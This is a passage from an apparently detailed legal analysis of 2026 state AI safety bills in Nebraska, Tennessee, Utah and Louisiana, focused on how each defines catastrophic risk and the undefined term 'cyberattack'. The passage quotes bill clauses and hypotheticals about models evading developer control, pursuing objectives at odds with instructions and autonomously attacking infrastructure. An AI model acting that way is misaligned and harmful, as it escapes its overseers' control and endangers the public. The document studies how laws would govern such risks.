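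The committee then voted 7 to 0, with one member absent, to advance the bill with amendment AM 2618. According to the Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement* (2026), the amendment would have replaced the bill's entire text with Senator Dave Murman's LB 939, the Saving Human Connection Act. LB 939 would have required platforms with human-like chatbots to put users' interests ahead of profit, and would have kept minors away from human-like features. The amendment would also have removed the cyberattack clause, along with the rest of the rules for frontier developers.

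The committee statement gives no reason for the replacement. The committee filed its amendment on March 24, four days after the White House published a legislative framework that opposed state regulation of AI development but left some room for child protection. The new text fits the framework well, but the timing alone does not show that it caused the change.

The same statement summarizes the original clause loosely, listing "mass casualty cyberattacks" among the catastrophic risks without mentioning the autonomy condition or the billion-dollar alternative. It also gives the chatbot threshold as 10 million monthly users, but the bill sets it at one million.

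Storer had made LB 1083 her priority bill in February, and the committee's vote sent it to General File, the first stage of floor debate. LegiScan's *NE LB1083* (2026) shows no floor vote on the amendment, and the Legislature indefinitely postponed the bill on April 17, 2026, ending it. The introduced text, which includes the California clause, is the only version the Legislature printed as the bill.

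### Tennessee's definition before the floor vote

Representative Jason Zachary filed HB 1898 in Tennessee on January 22, 2026, and Senator Ken Yager sponsored the companion bill, SB 2171. LegiList's *HB 1898* (2026) has the fullest account of the definition. It is an unofficial copy of a bill summary from late March, before the House adopted any floor amendment. The summary does not identify the version it describes, which is most likely the introduced one.

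It includes the cyberattack clause with the full autonomy condition, the same neighboring crimes as in California, and the three exclusions. Like LB 1083, the bill pairs these rules with duties for large chatbot providers, though it has separate plans for public safety and child safety. The three texts compare as follows:

| Provision | California SB 53 | Nebraska LB 1083 | Tennessee HB 1898, as summarized in March |
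|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Named, not defined | Named, not defined | Named, no definition in the summary |
| Autonomy condition | "No meaningful" oversight | Same | Same |
| Casualty threshold for catastrophic risk | More than 50 | More than 50 | "50 people" |
| Damage threshold | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Loss of equity value | Does not count | No rule | Does not count |
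| Theft of weights reportable without injury | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rulemaking | None on these terms | Attorney General may update four definitions | Department of Safety may make rules to carry out the act |
| Maximum penalty for large frontier developers | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Tennessee's rulemaking power is closer to New York's than to Nebraska's. The Department of Safety, in consultation with the Attorney General's office, could have made rules to implement the whole act, and those rules could presumably have defined "cyberattack".

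The casualty threshold is uncertain by one person. The summary defines catastrophic risk using the death or serious injury of "50 people", but describes critical safety incidents using "more than 50 people". Under a literal reading, a developer would have had to plan for an attack that harmed exactly 50 people but would not have had to report one as a materialized catastrophic risk. That result seems unintended, and the rest of the summary's definition follows California's almost word for word, so the omission of "more than" is probably an accident. Only the bill's text could confirm this.

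### What the amendments changed

The House adopted three amendments to HB 1898 on April 16, 2026, and passed the bill the same day by 94 votes to 0, according to LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026). LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) lists the amendments as HA0850 and HA0851, both from March, and HA1108, from April. Neither the text of the amendments nor the amended bill was found for this comparison, so it is unclear whether the version the House passed kept, limited or removed the word "cyberattack".

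StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026) reports that amendments narrowed the definition of "catastrophic risk" by "emphasizing extreme, high-consequence harms", but it does not quote the new definition. According to the article, Doris told Tennessee's AI Advisory Council that the White House had reviewed the bill and that the language before the Senate included its feedback. The article says it is unclear which amendments came from the White House.

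The amendments may not have changed this definition much. The definition in the March summary already required mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, so it emphasized extreme harms. The Memphis Flyer reported the requirement that a chatbot have at least a million monthly users when the bill was introduced, though StateScoop attributes it to an amendment. Nebraska's closely related bill, as introduced in January, included the revenue thresholds, the public summaries of risk assessments and the exception for academic research, which StateScoop also lists as changes. StateScoop may have mistaken some original features of the Tennessee bill for amendments.

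Other changes seem more likely to be real. StateScoop describes an exclusion for chatbots in video games and customer service, which the March summary does not mention. A trade association's letter of April 10 describes a provision that would void the act once Congress enacted a federal AI framework. The summary describes only a milder provision, which would let state officials accept compliance with a comparable federal rule. If the letter is right, an amendment may have added the stronger provision, which would have removed the cyberattack clause from Tennessee law along with the rest of the act.

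The two chambers seem to have considered at least one amendment in common. BillTrack50's *TN SB2171* (2026) lists a fiscal memo for Senate amendment SA1031 under the number 17065, the number LegiScan gives for House amendment HA1108. Senators had filed five amendments by April 14.

### The industry's objections

In its April 10 letter, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) objected that HB 1898 relied on "outdated and overly broad" concepts of catastrophic risk. It said California and New York had moved away from similar language after negotiations with industry.

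This criticism is wrong if it refers to the definition in the March summary. That definition, including its cyberattack clause, matches the law California enacted, and Governor Hochul had signed amendments adopting the same language in New York two weeks before CCIA wrote. CCIA did not quote the language it wanted changed, and its criticism would be fairer if it meant the list of critical safety incidents. Tennessee's list included theft of model weights without injury and losses of control that only increased risk. California's final law counts those two kinds of incident only if they cause death or bodily injury, a limit the legislature appears to have added by amendment.

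CCIA also warned that the bill could cover many general-purpose AI systems "without clear, evidence-based thresholds". But the duty to assess catastrophic risk would have applied to few companies, because it was limited to frontier developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million, counting affiliates. The complaint about evidence is stronger, since neither the Tennessee summary nor SB 53 explains why the threshold should be 50 victims or $1 billion.

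NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, objected more to how the definition is used than to its wording. In *Letter of Opposition*, its vice president Amy Bos (2026) argued to the Senate Judiciary Committee on March 23 that the required disclosures raise serious First Amendment concerns. She wrote that since the Supreme Court's 2018 decision in *NIFLA v. Becerra*, courts have looked more strictly at compelled statements that go beyond plain, uncontroversial facts. A safety plan has to explain how a company "defines and assesses thresholds" for catastrophic risk, which Bos considers a matter of corporate judgment.

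The cyberattack clause illustrates her point well. A company can report as fact how often its model broke into a test network, but it has to give an opinion to explain when that ability becomes a risk of a billion-dollar attack. A narrower definition would require companies to publish fewer opinions, but it would not answer the objection, which applies equally to the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

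Bos also argued that the bill held developers responsible for how other people use their models. This objection fits the cyberattack clause poorly, because the clause excludes attacks that people meaningfully supervise. The penalties were also for breaking the bill's rules on matters such as plans, reports and false statements, not for the attack itself.

In a second letter, to the Senate Commerce and Labor Committee on April 6, NetChoice (2026) described a hypothetical Nashville health-care startup with a dozen employees and $3 million in seed funding. NetChoice claimed the bill would force the startup to hire third-party auditors and draft catastrophic risk assessments to "undefined standards". But a company of that size would have been far below the revenue threshold for those assessments. The March summary mentions no mandatory audit, though the bill requires large developers to describe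 how they use third parties to assess risk.

The phrase "undefined standards" is accurate for the largest developers. They would have had to choose their own thresholds for a dangerous cyberattack and, unless the Department of Safety issued rules, their own definition of "cyberattack." Supporters of the bill wanted companies to choose their own standards, as Doris had explained in Nebraska, but NetChoice regards that freedom as a source of legal risk.

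Tom Schatz (2026), president of the Council for Citizens Against Government Waste, likewise called the bill's language "ambiguous and vague" in a letter to House members. None of these letters mentions cyberattacks, although the undefined term would have been an obvious example of vagueness.

### The sponsors' answer and the end of the bill

Supporters and opponents disagreed most sharply about federal policy. Doris told the advisory council that HB 1898 qualified for the exceptions in the administration's policy because it dealt with child safety and transparency and did not regulate how companies build models. Bos had already argued that the child-safety exception was narrow and that the duties on catastrophic risk fell "well outside" it.

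Bos has the better argument on the cyberattack clause. Putting child-safety rules in the same bill does not make a disclosure about autonomous hacking a child-protection measure. Doris's stronger point is that the White House had reviewed the text and legislators had used its feedback. If so, a federal lawsuit against the resulting law would have been less likely, though the review does not mean the White House endorsed the bill.

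Doris also described the bill as "a bridge to potential federal action", because state officials could accept compliance with a comparable federal standard on incident reporting. Zachary similarly told the House Commerce Committee that the text would not supersede federal action, according to Citizen Portal's *Tennessee committee advances AI‑safety bill requiring disclosures, AG reporting for major models* (2026), a machine-written summary of the hearing. The committee approved the bill 20 to 0.

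The Senate sent SB 2171 back to its Commerce and Labor Committee on April 15, the day before the unanimous House vote. HB 1898 reached the Senate on April 20 but passed only the first of the Senate's considerations. BillTrack50 lists SB 2171 as dead on April 24, and TACIR's *Research Plan* (2026), a paper from Tennessee's commission on intergovernmental relations, confirms that the bill did not pass.

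The commission is now studying AI and child safety, with a final report due in January 2027. That study comes from a different bill, on training AI in ways that might encourage suicide and other harms. The study's research plan does not mention cyberattacks or catastrophic risk.

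## Utah HB 286: the clause reworded

Like the Nebraska and Tennessee bills, Utah's HB 286 combines rules for frontier developers with rules for chatbots that minors use. But its drafters reworded California's definition of catastrophic risk instead of copying it. They moved the autonomy condition from the start of the cyberattack clause to the end, which left it unclear whether the clause also covers attacks that people direct.

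Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican who once worked at Google, introduced the bill on January 19, 2026. His press release, published in Utah Policy as *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, describes the bill as a guard against "the most severe risks" from advanced AI but does not mention cyberattacks. The Secure AI Project and Encode AI, a youth advocacy group, backed the bill.

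### Two definitions in place of one

SB 53 puts the thresholds and the three kinds of model behavior into one definition. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), the introduced version of HB 286, uses two. A "catastrophic loss" is the death or serious bodily injury of more than 50 individuals, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. A "catastrophic risk" is the risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to such a loss in one of three ways, which follow California's list. The bill keeps California's single-incident rule and three exclusions, and does not define "cyberattack".

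The split leaves the thresholds unchanged and makes the rule on share prices easy to notice. HB 286 excludes "loss of value of equity" in the definition of catastrophic loss, whereas California has the rule in a separate section and Nebraska's bill omits it. HB 286 does not use the new term in its list of critical safety incidents, which repeats the 50-person and $1 billion thresholds without the equity rule. The omission probably makes no difference, because the harm must also result from a materialized catastrophic risk, which already requires a catastrophic loss.

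The split also removed the words that plainly made the model the actor. In SB 53, the harm comes from an incident "involving a frontier model doing" one of the three things. Under a literal reading of HB 286, the developer's development, storage, use or deployment of the model contributes to the loss "by" engaging in a cyberattack. The drafters must still have meant the model, because "evading control of the frontier developer or user" makes little sense with any other actor.

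### Two readings of the autonomy condition

California's SB 53 refers to conduct "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision that is either a cyberattack or" one of the listed crimes. The oversight condition comes first, and "either" ties it to both cyberattacks and the listed crimes. A qualifier that precedes a list usually applies to every item in it. LegiSource's *Canons of Statutory Construction*, an article from Colorado's legislative staff, illustrates this rule with a license to hunt "blue deer, moose, and fish", under which the moose and fish must also be blue.

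Utah's version covers "engaging in a cyberattack, or conduct that, if committed by an individual, would constitute" murder, assault, extortion or theft "under Utah law, without meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The closing condition about oversight could apply to cyberattacks as well as the four crimes, in which case the clause means the same as California's. It could also apply only to the four crimes, which are nearest to it in the sentence, in which case a cyberattack by a model counts however closely people supervise it. Under either reading, the condition does not extend to weapons or to evading control, because semicolons and separate numbers set those items apart.

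Courts have a rule for each reading. Under the *last-antecedent rule*, a trailing phrase modifies only what comes immediately before it, while under the *series-qualifier rule* it modifies the whole list. LawProse describes how the US Supreme Court split over the two rules in *Lockhart v. United States* (2016), which involved a federal statute on "aggravated sexual abuse, sexual abuse, or abusive sexual conduct involving a minor or ward". The majority applied "involving a minor or ward" only to abusive sexual conduct, while Justice Elena Kagan, in dissent, applied it to all three crimes. *Lockhart* would not bind a Utah court interpreting a Utah law, but it shows that experienced judges can disagree about a sentence with this structure.

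Utah's closest case supports the second reading. In *Wells Fargo Armored Service Corp. v. Public Service Commission* (1981), the Utah Supreme Court considered a statute that exempted certain vehicles from regulation. The statute listed armored cars, then vehicles used as "hearses, ambulances, or licensed taxicabs", and ended with a phrase about operating within 15 miles of a city. The court let stand a ruling that the 15-mile limit did not apply to armored cars, so Brink's could operate them statewide without regulation. If a court read HB 286 the same way, the autonomy condition would not apply to cyberattacks.

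A difference in wording weakens the comparison. The older statute started a new clause with "or when used as" before it mentioned hearses, so the limit was part of that new clause. HB 286 uses a single verb, "engaging in", for both the cyberattack and the other conduct, and "without meaningful human oversight" naturally reads as describing how the model engages in either. The 1981 court also gave some weight to the commission's interpretation. No agency had interpreted HB 286, and by the time of *Summit Operating, LLC v. Utah State Tax Commission* (2012), the Utah Supreme Court was giving no deference to a state commission's conclusions of law.

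Justice Hall's dissent in the armored-car case supports the first reading. He argued that items in a series separated only by commas form a single class, and that legislators who wanted to set armored cars apart would have used a semicolon. HB 286's drafters used semicolons between their three numbered items and only a comma after "cyberattack".

Utah's judges have never treated the last-antecedent rule as decisive. In *Day v. Meek* (1999), a malpractice case about a sponge a surgeon left in a patient, the Utah Supreme Court repeated its earlier description of such rules as "useful guides, but poor masters". A trailing phrase may modify several earlier terms "of the same character" if the natural sense requires it. The rule could not settle the question in *Day*, so the court looked at the whole statute and rejected a reading that would have rewarded doctors for hiding their mistakes. In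 *Summit Operating*, the court applied the rule to a tax exemption for new gas wells, then checked the result against the surrounding sections and earlier versions of the law.

Those wider checks do not settle how to read HB 286. Neither reading is absurd, since legislators might reasonably want developers to plan for supervised cyberattacks just as they plan for people who seek help with weapons. A court could compare the bill with SB 53, its obvious source, but the comparison could support either reading. The drafters may have been rewording California's sentence without meaning to change its effect, or they may have moved the condition on purpose.

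The comma before "without" is some evidence for the first reading. *The Doctrine of the Last Antecedent* (2022), an article published by the legal writers' society Scribes, quotes the traditional view that a comma before a qualifying phrase suggests the phrase applies to every antecedent. In HB 286, however, the comma may only close off "under Utah law". The article also quotes critics who think the last-antecedent rule has caused as much confusion as the ambiguous phrases it is supposed to clarify.

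The first reading seems better, mainly because of the single verb and the similarity to SB 53. But the other side would have had a respectable argument based on *Wells Fargo*, and the drafters could have avoided the dispute by keeping California's word order.

### What the second reading would add

The readings differ only for attacks that a model carries out under human direction. The table assumes that the harm exceeds one of the thresholds:

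| Attack | SB 53 | HB 286 if the condition covers cyberattacks | HB 286 if it covers only the other crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model attacks a payment network with nobody supervising it | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A gang approves each step while a model breaks into a hospital network | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| A person breaks into the network by following a model's written instructions | Not covered | Not covered | Probably not covered |
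| A gang directs a model's extortion campaign, with no hacking | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Even on the second reading, the model itself must engage in the attack. Merely advising a hacker is probably not enough, so HB 286 would still be narrower on this point than California's vetoed SB 1047, which counted "precise instructions". It would, however, cover an attack on a power company in which a foreign military unit steered the model, because the government exclusion does not extend to foreign states.

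The second reading would also give developers more to assess. Under the California clause, the main question is how much damage a model could do when people leave it alone. If supervised attacks count too, a developer must also ask what a skilled team could do with the model while choosing its targets and correcting its mistakes. A model could reach the second danger level well before the first, because its operators can rescue it when it gets stuck. (The Michigan and Illinois bills discussed below raise the question of whether a law should have an autonomy condition at all.)

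### A plainer change on weapons

Another edit clearly widens the definition. SB 53 covers only "expert-level assistance" with a weapon, while HB 286 covers "providing assistance" at any level of expertise. A model that helped a group find a supplier or translate a technical manual would have provided assistance, though perhaps not at an expert level.

Dropping "expert-level" extends the bill's reach, and moving the autonomy condition may extend it further, but the "materially contribute" standard and the exclusion for public information still limit the effect of both edits. Some of the other edits to the clause, such as replacing "with no meaningful" with "without meaningful", do not change its meaning.

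### The introduced bill and the first substitute

On January 27, the House Economic Development and Workforce Services Committee voted 8 to 0, with two members not voting, to recommend replacing the bill with a new version (Utah House of Representatives, 2026). This first substitute, the revised *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (Utah Legislature, 2026), defines catastrophic loss and catastrophic risk in exactly the same words as the original bill. It therefore keeps the misplaced condition, and its text does not show what the drafters meant by it.

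The substitute's main addition is an enforcement fund. Penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one would have gone into it. With the Legislature's approval, the Attorney General could have used the money to pay for investigations and for experts in frontier models, who could have helped decide whether people had meaningfully supervised a particular attack.

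The substitute also corrects a cross-reference. The introduced bill's whistleblower rules refer to the bill's first part by the wrong title, "Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection". That phrase appears in the titles of Tennessee's HB 1898 and Illinois's SB 3261, so it looks like a remnant of a shared template.

Neither version gave a state agency the power to resolve the ambiguity. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy could have made rules on how to report incidents and on accepting federal reports in place of state ones, but not on what the definitions mean. Starting in November 2027, the office would have had to send legislators annual recommendations for changing the law, which could have included moving the condition back to the front.

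### The executive order and its child-safety exception

President Trump had already set out to limit state AI laws. He signed Executive Order 14365, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on December 11, 2025. The order calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. It does not override any state law by itself, but gives instructions to federal officials:

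- The Attorney General must set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy.
- The Secretary of Commerce must identify "onerous" state AI laws, including any that may compel disclosures in violation of the Constitution.
- States with such laws are to lose access to some federal broadband money, and agencies must consider attaching similar conditions to other grants.
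- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
- Two White House advisers must draft a proposal for Congress to preempt state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy.

The exception for child safety applies only to the last instruction. Under section 8(b), the advisers may not propose preempting "otherwise lawful" state laws on child safety, on AI data centers, or on a state's own use of AI. That section does not stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law or the Secretary of Commerce from listing one. The exception limits only what the advisers may ask Congress to preempt, though KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026) calls it an exception to federal preemption.

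The exception would have helped only the chatbot half of HB 286. NetChoice made a similar argument about Tennessee's bill. The order has no exception for transparency rules, and its instructions on disclosure suggest particular suspicion of them.

The task force could not have sued over HB 286 while it was only a bill. The instruction on grants was more relevant, because agencies could withhold money from states that enacted a conflicting law.

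### How the bill ended

Senate Majority Leader Kirk Cullimore, a Republican, said in January that HB 286 could "conflict with the intent of the executive order", according to KSL's *Deadly AI relationships with children?* (2026). He worried that the bill would influence how companies build future models. His concern had some basis because a large developer would have had to follow its own published plan, although the bill sets no design standards.

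The House took up the substitute on February 5 but "circled" it on a motion by Majority Leader Casey Snider, setting it aside without a final vote. The White House's memo *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026) did not cause this first delay, because it is dated February 12, a week after FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) page shows the House circling the bill. UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) instead places the memo days before the motion. Private pressure might have caused the delay, since Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of February 15 reports that White House officials had spent the previous two weeks urging Fiefia not to advance the bill.

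The one-sentence memo calls HB 286 an "unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda" and gives no reasons. A source told Axios that officials had not offered any changes that would make the bill acceptable. Michael McKell, the bill's Senate sponsor, said the White House had raised national security concerns, but KUER reports that he did not explain them. A White House official later said in NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026) that the administration had never told a state it could not protect children. If so, the administration may have been objecting to the bill's rules on frontier models, though no official is on record objecting to the cyberattack clause.

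David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had criticized California's law for adding to a patchwork of state rules. That objection applies more strongly to Utah's reworded clause than to an exact copy like Illinois's, because a developer would have had to consider whether Utah's list of dangerous attacks was longer than California's.

The House struck the bill's enacting clause on March 6, according to PRIA's *Utah H.B. 286* (2026), and filed it with the session's other failed bills. In Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026), Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group, said the memo had created enough "confusion and conflicting opinions" to doom the bill. House Speaker Mike Schultz said legislators would keep studying the proposal.

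## Louisiana SB 474: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure

Louisiana's SB 474 limits California's cyberattack clause, which applies to any victim, to attacks on "critical infrastructure systems", such as power grids, hospitals and ports. Senator Gregory Miller introduced the bill, the Protecting Louisiana's Infrastructure from Artificial Intelligence Risk Act, on March 31, 2026, and it stalled in the Senate three weeks later. A neighboring item on felonies also covers hacking, so the limit on targets narrows the bill less than it seems to. The bill also uses the term "critical infrastructure" in its list of reportable incidents, which makes that list longer than California's.

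### The definition and its four items

The original text of Miller's *Senate Bill No. 474* (2026) and the engrossed text of Miller's *Senate Bill No. 474* (2026) define catastrophic risk in identical words. The opening follows California's, including the thresholds of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

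- gives "expert-level assistance" with a chemical or biological weapon, for example by identifying new agents or giving detailed instructions for producing or dispersing them;
- engages in or "materially" facilitates a cyberattack on critical infrastructure systems, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, "where cyberattacks result in or poses a substantial risk of" physical harm, environmental damage or significant disruption of essential services;
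- does something, also without meaningful human oversight, that would be a state or federal felony if a human did it, including extortion, fraud, theft and unauthorized access to computer systems;
- evades the control of its developer or user in a way that shows it autonomously pursuing objectives at odds with their instructions or safety protocols.

California puts cyberattacks and other crimes in one item, while Miller listed them separately. He also left out radiological and nuclear weapons. The three exclusions match California's, except that the exclusion for lawful government activity covers the state government as well as the federal government. A lawful hacking operation by the Louisiana State Police would therefore be excluded.

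The Senate adopted two sets of floor amendments on April 21. The ten in Miller's *Senate Floor Amendments* (2026) mostly correct cross-references, and the three in Miller's *Senate Floor Amendments* (2026) on behalf of the Legislative Bureau fix small wording errors. None of them changes the definitions of catastrophic risk, critical infrastructure or critical safety incident, or corrects the ungrammatical phrase "cyberattacks result in or poses".

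### What counts as critical infrastructure

SB 474 defines critical infrastructure as physical or virtual systems, assets and networks that are "so vital to the state or the United States" that losing them would have a debilitating impact on public health, public safety or economic security. California's vetoed SB 1047 had a similar test but looked only at effects in California. Louisiana's definition then gives a list of examples, "without limitation":

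- energy production and refining facilities;
- healthcare delivery systems;
- shipping port operations and logistics systems;
- water treatment and distribution systems;
- electrical generation and transmission systems;
- natural gas pipeline systems;
- petrochemical manufacturing facilities.

The list doesn't include banks, telephone networks or cloud computing companies, but some of them could qualify under the general test. A payment network that most of the country's shops depend on is plainly important to economic security, while a regional chain of furniture stores is not, even if an attack on it costs a great deal.

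The bill is less clear about whether everything of a listed kind qualifies automatically. A two-doctor clinic delivers healthcare, but its closure would not debilitate Louisiana. A court could decide that the clinic qualifies because healthcare is on the list, or it could require the clinic to meet the general test too. This would seldom matter for catastrophic risk, because an attack that passes either threshold will usually hit something large. It matters more for incident reports, which often have no threshold.

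The cyberattack clause has its own, shorter list of critical infrastructure, which includes hospital information technology and port navigation but not refineries, pipelines or petrochemical plants. The omission probably has no effect, because this list is also open-ended and the general definition includes all three.

The infrastructure can be outside Louisiana, but it must be vital to the United States. A power grid in Ohio could meet that test, but one in Germany probably wouldn't. California's clause covers power grids in both places.

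The words about physical harm, environmental damage and disruption may also exclude some attacks on infrastructure. Suppose a model copies the records of 20 million hospital patients without interrupting anyone's care. If the phrase describes the particular attack, the clause covers this theft only if the theft creates a substantial risk of one of those harms. If the phrase describes the kind of system under attack, the clause could cover the theft, because attacks on hospital systems often endanger patients. The plural "cyberattacks" favors the second reading, but that reading would make the phrase almost redundant, since critical infrastructure already means systems whose loss would be debilitating. The first reading is therefore more likely, and it would exclude most pure data theft.

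### Help with an attack

SB 53 covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out, whereas SB 474 also covers "materially facilitating" one. The autonomy condition excludes most of the cases this addition would otherwise cover.

If a hacker asks a model for code to break into a refinery's control system, tests the code and asks for corrections, the model has facilitated the attack, but the hacker has supervised both the model and the attack. The clause does not cover this case, though it is probably the most familiar way for a model to help a criminal.

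The clause is harder to apply when a model running unattended finds a flaw in a water utility's software and writes a working exploit. Suppose a gang later uses the exploit and directs every step of the attack. The supervision condition comes directly after "cyberattack" in the clause, so a developer could argue that the attack itself must be unsupervised, not just the model's help.

The condition is better read as describing what the model does. The same words plainly describe the model's conduct in the item on felonies, and there is no sign that Miller meant them differently one item earlier. On this reading, the weekend example would count as a catastrophic risk if the harm was large enough. So would a model that, unsupervised, helped another model attack a port.

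Miller put the condition in both the cyberattack item and the felony item, so it clearly applies to cyberattacks, whereas in Utah's bill this is unclear.

### Attacks on ordinary companies

SB 474's cyberattack clause alone would leave out many attacks that SB 53 covers. An unsupervised model could cause more than $1 billion in damage by wiping the servers of a retailer or a video-game company, without attacking critical infrastructure. The clause would also leave out attacks on most software suppliers, a serious omission because someone who corrupts one supplier's update can reach thousands of its customers at once.

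The item on felonies still covers most of these attacks. It expressly lists "unauthorized access to computer systems" and does not limit whose systems they are. An unsupervised model that breaks into a retailer's systems is doing something that would normally be a felony if a human did it on the same scale.

The felony item probably covers the hacking of ordinary companies. A developer could object that this reading makes the cyberattack clause's limit to critical infrastructure pointless, since courts try to avoid interpretations that leave part of a law without effect, and Miller described the intended targets carefully. But the clause would still have its own effect, because it covers facilitation without requiring proof that the help was a felony. The words "unauthorized access to computer systems" are also hard to explain if the bill was meant to ignore the hacking of ordinary companies.

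The table applies the two items to attacks whose harm exceeds one of the thresholds:

| Attack | SB 53's cyberattack clause | SB 474's cyberattack clause | SB 474's felony item |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unsupervised model shuts down a regional power grid | Covered | Covered | Probably covered |
| An unsupervised model wipes a retailer's servers | Covered | Not covered | Probably covered |
| An unsupervised model corrupts a software supplier's update, disabling ordinary businesses | Covered | Probably not covered | Probably covered |
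| The same kind of update disables hospitals | Covered | Arguable | Probably covered |
| A gang approves each step of a model's attack on a refinery | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The hospital case is arguable because the model breaks into the supplier, but the damage happens in the hospitals. The phrase "against critical infrastructure systems" fits well enough if the model attacked the supplier in order to reach the hospitals, but less well if the hospitals were accidental victims.

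The felony item can be hard to apply to AI models, however, because hacking felonies generally depend on what the person knew or intended and on whether they had permission to use the system. It is difficult to say what a model "intended". Permission can also be hard to determine, since companies often give AI agents real accounts and passwords. If an agent uses its own valid login to delete a logistics company's databases, a lawyer could dispute whether its access was unauthorized, though the deletion might be a different felony. SB 53 avoids some of these arguments by naming cyberattacks without tying them to any crime.

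The felony item also goes beyond California's list of crimes. Because Miller included fraud, the item would probably cover the falsified drug-trial data, which the Illinois act probably does not cover.

SB 474 also covers more models. Besides models trained with more than 10^26 operations, it includes those made with more than $5 million of computing through *knowledge distillation*, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one or its output. A small model that learned hacking skills from a frontier model could therefore count as a frontier model itself.

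### A longer list of reportable incidents

The phrase "critical infrastructure" narrows the cyberattack clause in the definition of catastrophic risk by adding a condition that an attack has to meet. In the list of critical safety incidents, it widens the duty to report by adding another way for an event to qualify.

California's items on model weights and loss of control both require death or bodily injury. SB 474 adds "a cyberattack against critical infrastructure" as an alternative in the weights item and "damage to critical infrastructure" as an alternative in the loss-of-control item.

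Neither addition has a casualty threshold, a damage threshold or an autonomy condition. Suppose thieves steal a model's weights and use the model, under close supervision, to attack a port. The attack delays ships for six hours and costs the port $3 million, but nobody is hurt. It isn't a catastrophic risk under either state's definition, and California's item on weights doesn't cover the theft. Louisiana's item would have required a report, possibly even if the attack had failed, because it requires a cyberattack but doesn't require any particular effect.

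A developer would often struggle to know that it had an incident to report. It might notice the theft of its weights but have no way to learn that the thieves had used them to attack a port. The 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that never linked the attack to its weights would probably not be late. The bill would also have let the public report incidents, so the port itself could have reported the attack to the state.

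The deadline falls to 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, or "an active cyberattack on critical infrastructure". An attack in progress must already qualify as a critical safety incident, so one by an ordinary criminal using a legitimate account with the developer would not trigger the deadline unless it fell under one of the listed types of incident.

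The additions would probably not have covered the Hugging Face intrusion, because an AI company's servers are probably not critical infrastructure. Nebraska's item on loss of control covered this kind of event better because it did not depend on the target.

Louisiana's list also includes an item on weapons that has no counterpart for hacking. A developer would have had to report that its model gave "specific and actionable" help with a chemical or biological weapon to someone who could not otherwise have obtained it, even if nobody used the weapon. The developer would not have had to report equally specific help with an attack on the power grid on that basis alone.

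Reports would have gone to the state Department of Justice, which could have passed them to the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The department's reporting form would have had to include a question on whether an incident posed any risk to energy, healthcare or port infrastructure, in Louisiana or elsewhere.

The floor amendments did not correct some errors in the whistleblower rules. The bill protects employees who reveal violations of sections 3111.2 and 3111.3, which contain the definitions and the rules on frameworks, but the duty to report incidents is in section 3111.4. An employee who revealed that the company had concealed an attack on a port might therefore not have been protected unless the disclosure also concerned a catastrophic risk or another violation.

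### What developers would have had to publish

SB 474 would have required large frontier developers to include in their frontier AI frameworks specific thresholds for cybersecurity capabilities "that may be used to compromise critical infrastructure", specific measures to reduce those risks, and a plan for responding to attacks. California's SB 53 lets a developer decide how much attention to give cyberattacks among the catastrophic risks. Under SB 474, large developers would also have had to summarize an assessment of the model's cybersecurity capabilities in each transparency report.

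The words "may be used" do not specify who uses the capability. They could require a developer to consider what skilled hackers might do with its model, as well as what the model might do alone. But the requirement is part of a broader duty to set thresholds for catastrophic risk, so a developer could argue that only unsupervised attacks matter. A cautious company would probably have assessed both.

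Independent auditors would have checked compliance with the frameworks every year from July 2028. The maximum penalty was $1 million for a first violation and $10 million for a later violation of the same requirement, compared with $3 million for later violations in New York and Illinois.

### The missing definition of "cyberattack"

The Louisiana Legislature's official summary, *Digest SB 474 Engrossed* (2026), lists 15 defined terms, but "cyberattack" is not among them. The digest carries a disclaimer that it is not evidence of legislative intent, but the main list of definitions in the engrossed text has the same 15 terms, and the whistleblower section doesn't define the word either.

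The lack of a definition of "cyberattack" causes more trouble in Louisiana than in California. The thresholds in a definition of catastrophic risk exclude minor events, however "cyberattack" is interpreted. SB 474 has no such threshold for incidents involving stolen weights. If thieves used a stolen model to scan a hospital's network for weaknesses, or to send its staff a few fraudulent emails, the developer's duty to report could depend entirely on whether that counted as a cyberattack.

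The bill also provides no easy way to settle the question. Each year, the Department of Justice would have recommended changes to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" after considering new cyber threats and the views of infrastructure operators. The bill gives the department no express power to define "cyberattack" or to revise the list of critical infrastructure.

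### The bill's end on the Senate calendar

Miller appears to have left no written explanation of SB 474, and the bill has no findings or statement of purpose. Any reasons he gave would be in the Legislature's video of the hearing and floor sessions. The bill's text gives some indication of his concerns, since it singles out refineries, ports, gas pipelines and petrochemical plants. These are a large part of Louisiana's economy, and a general list of critical infrastructure might not have named them.

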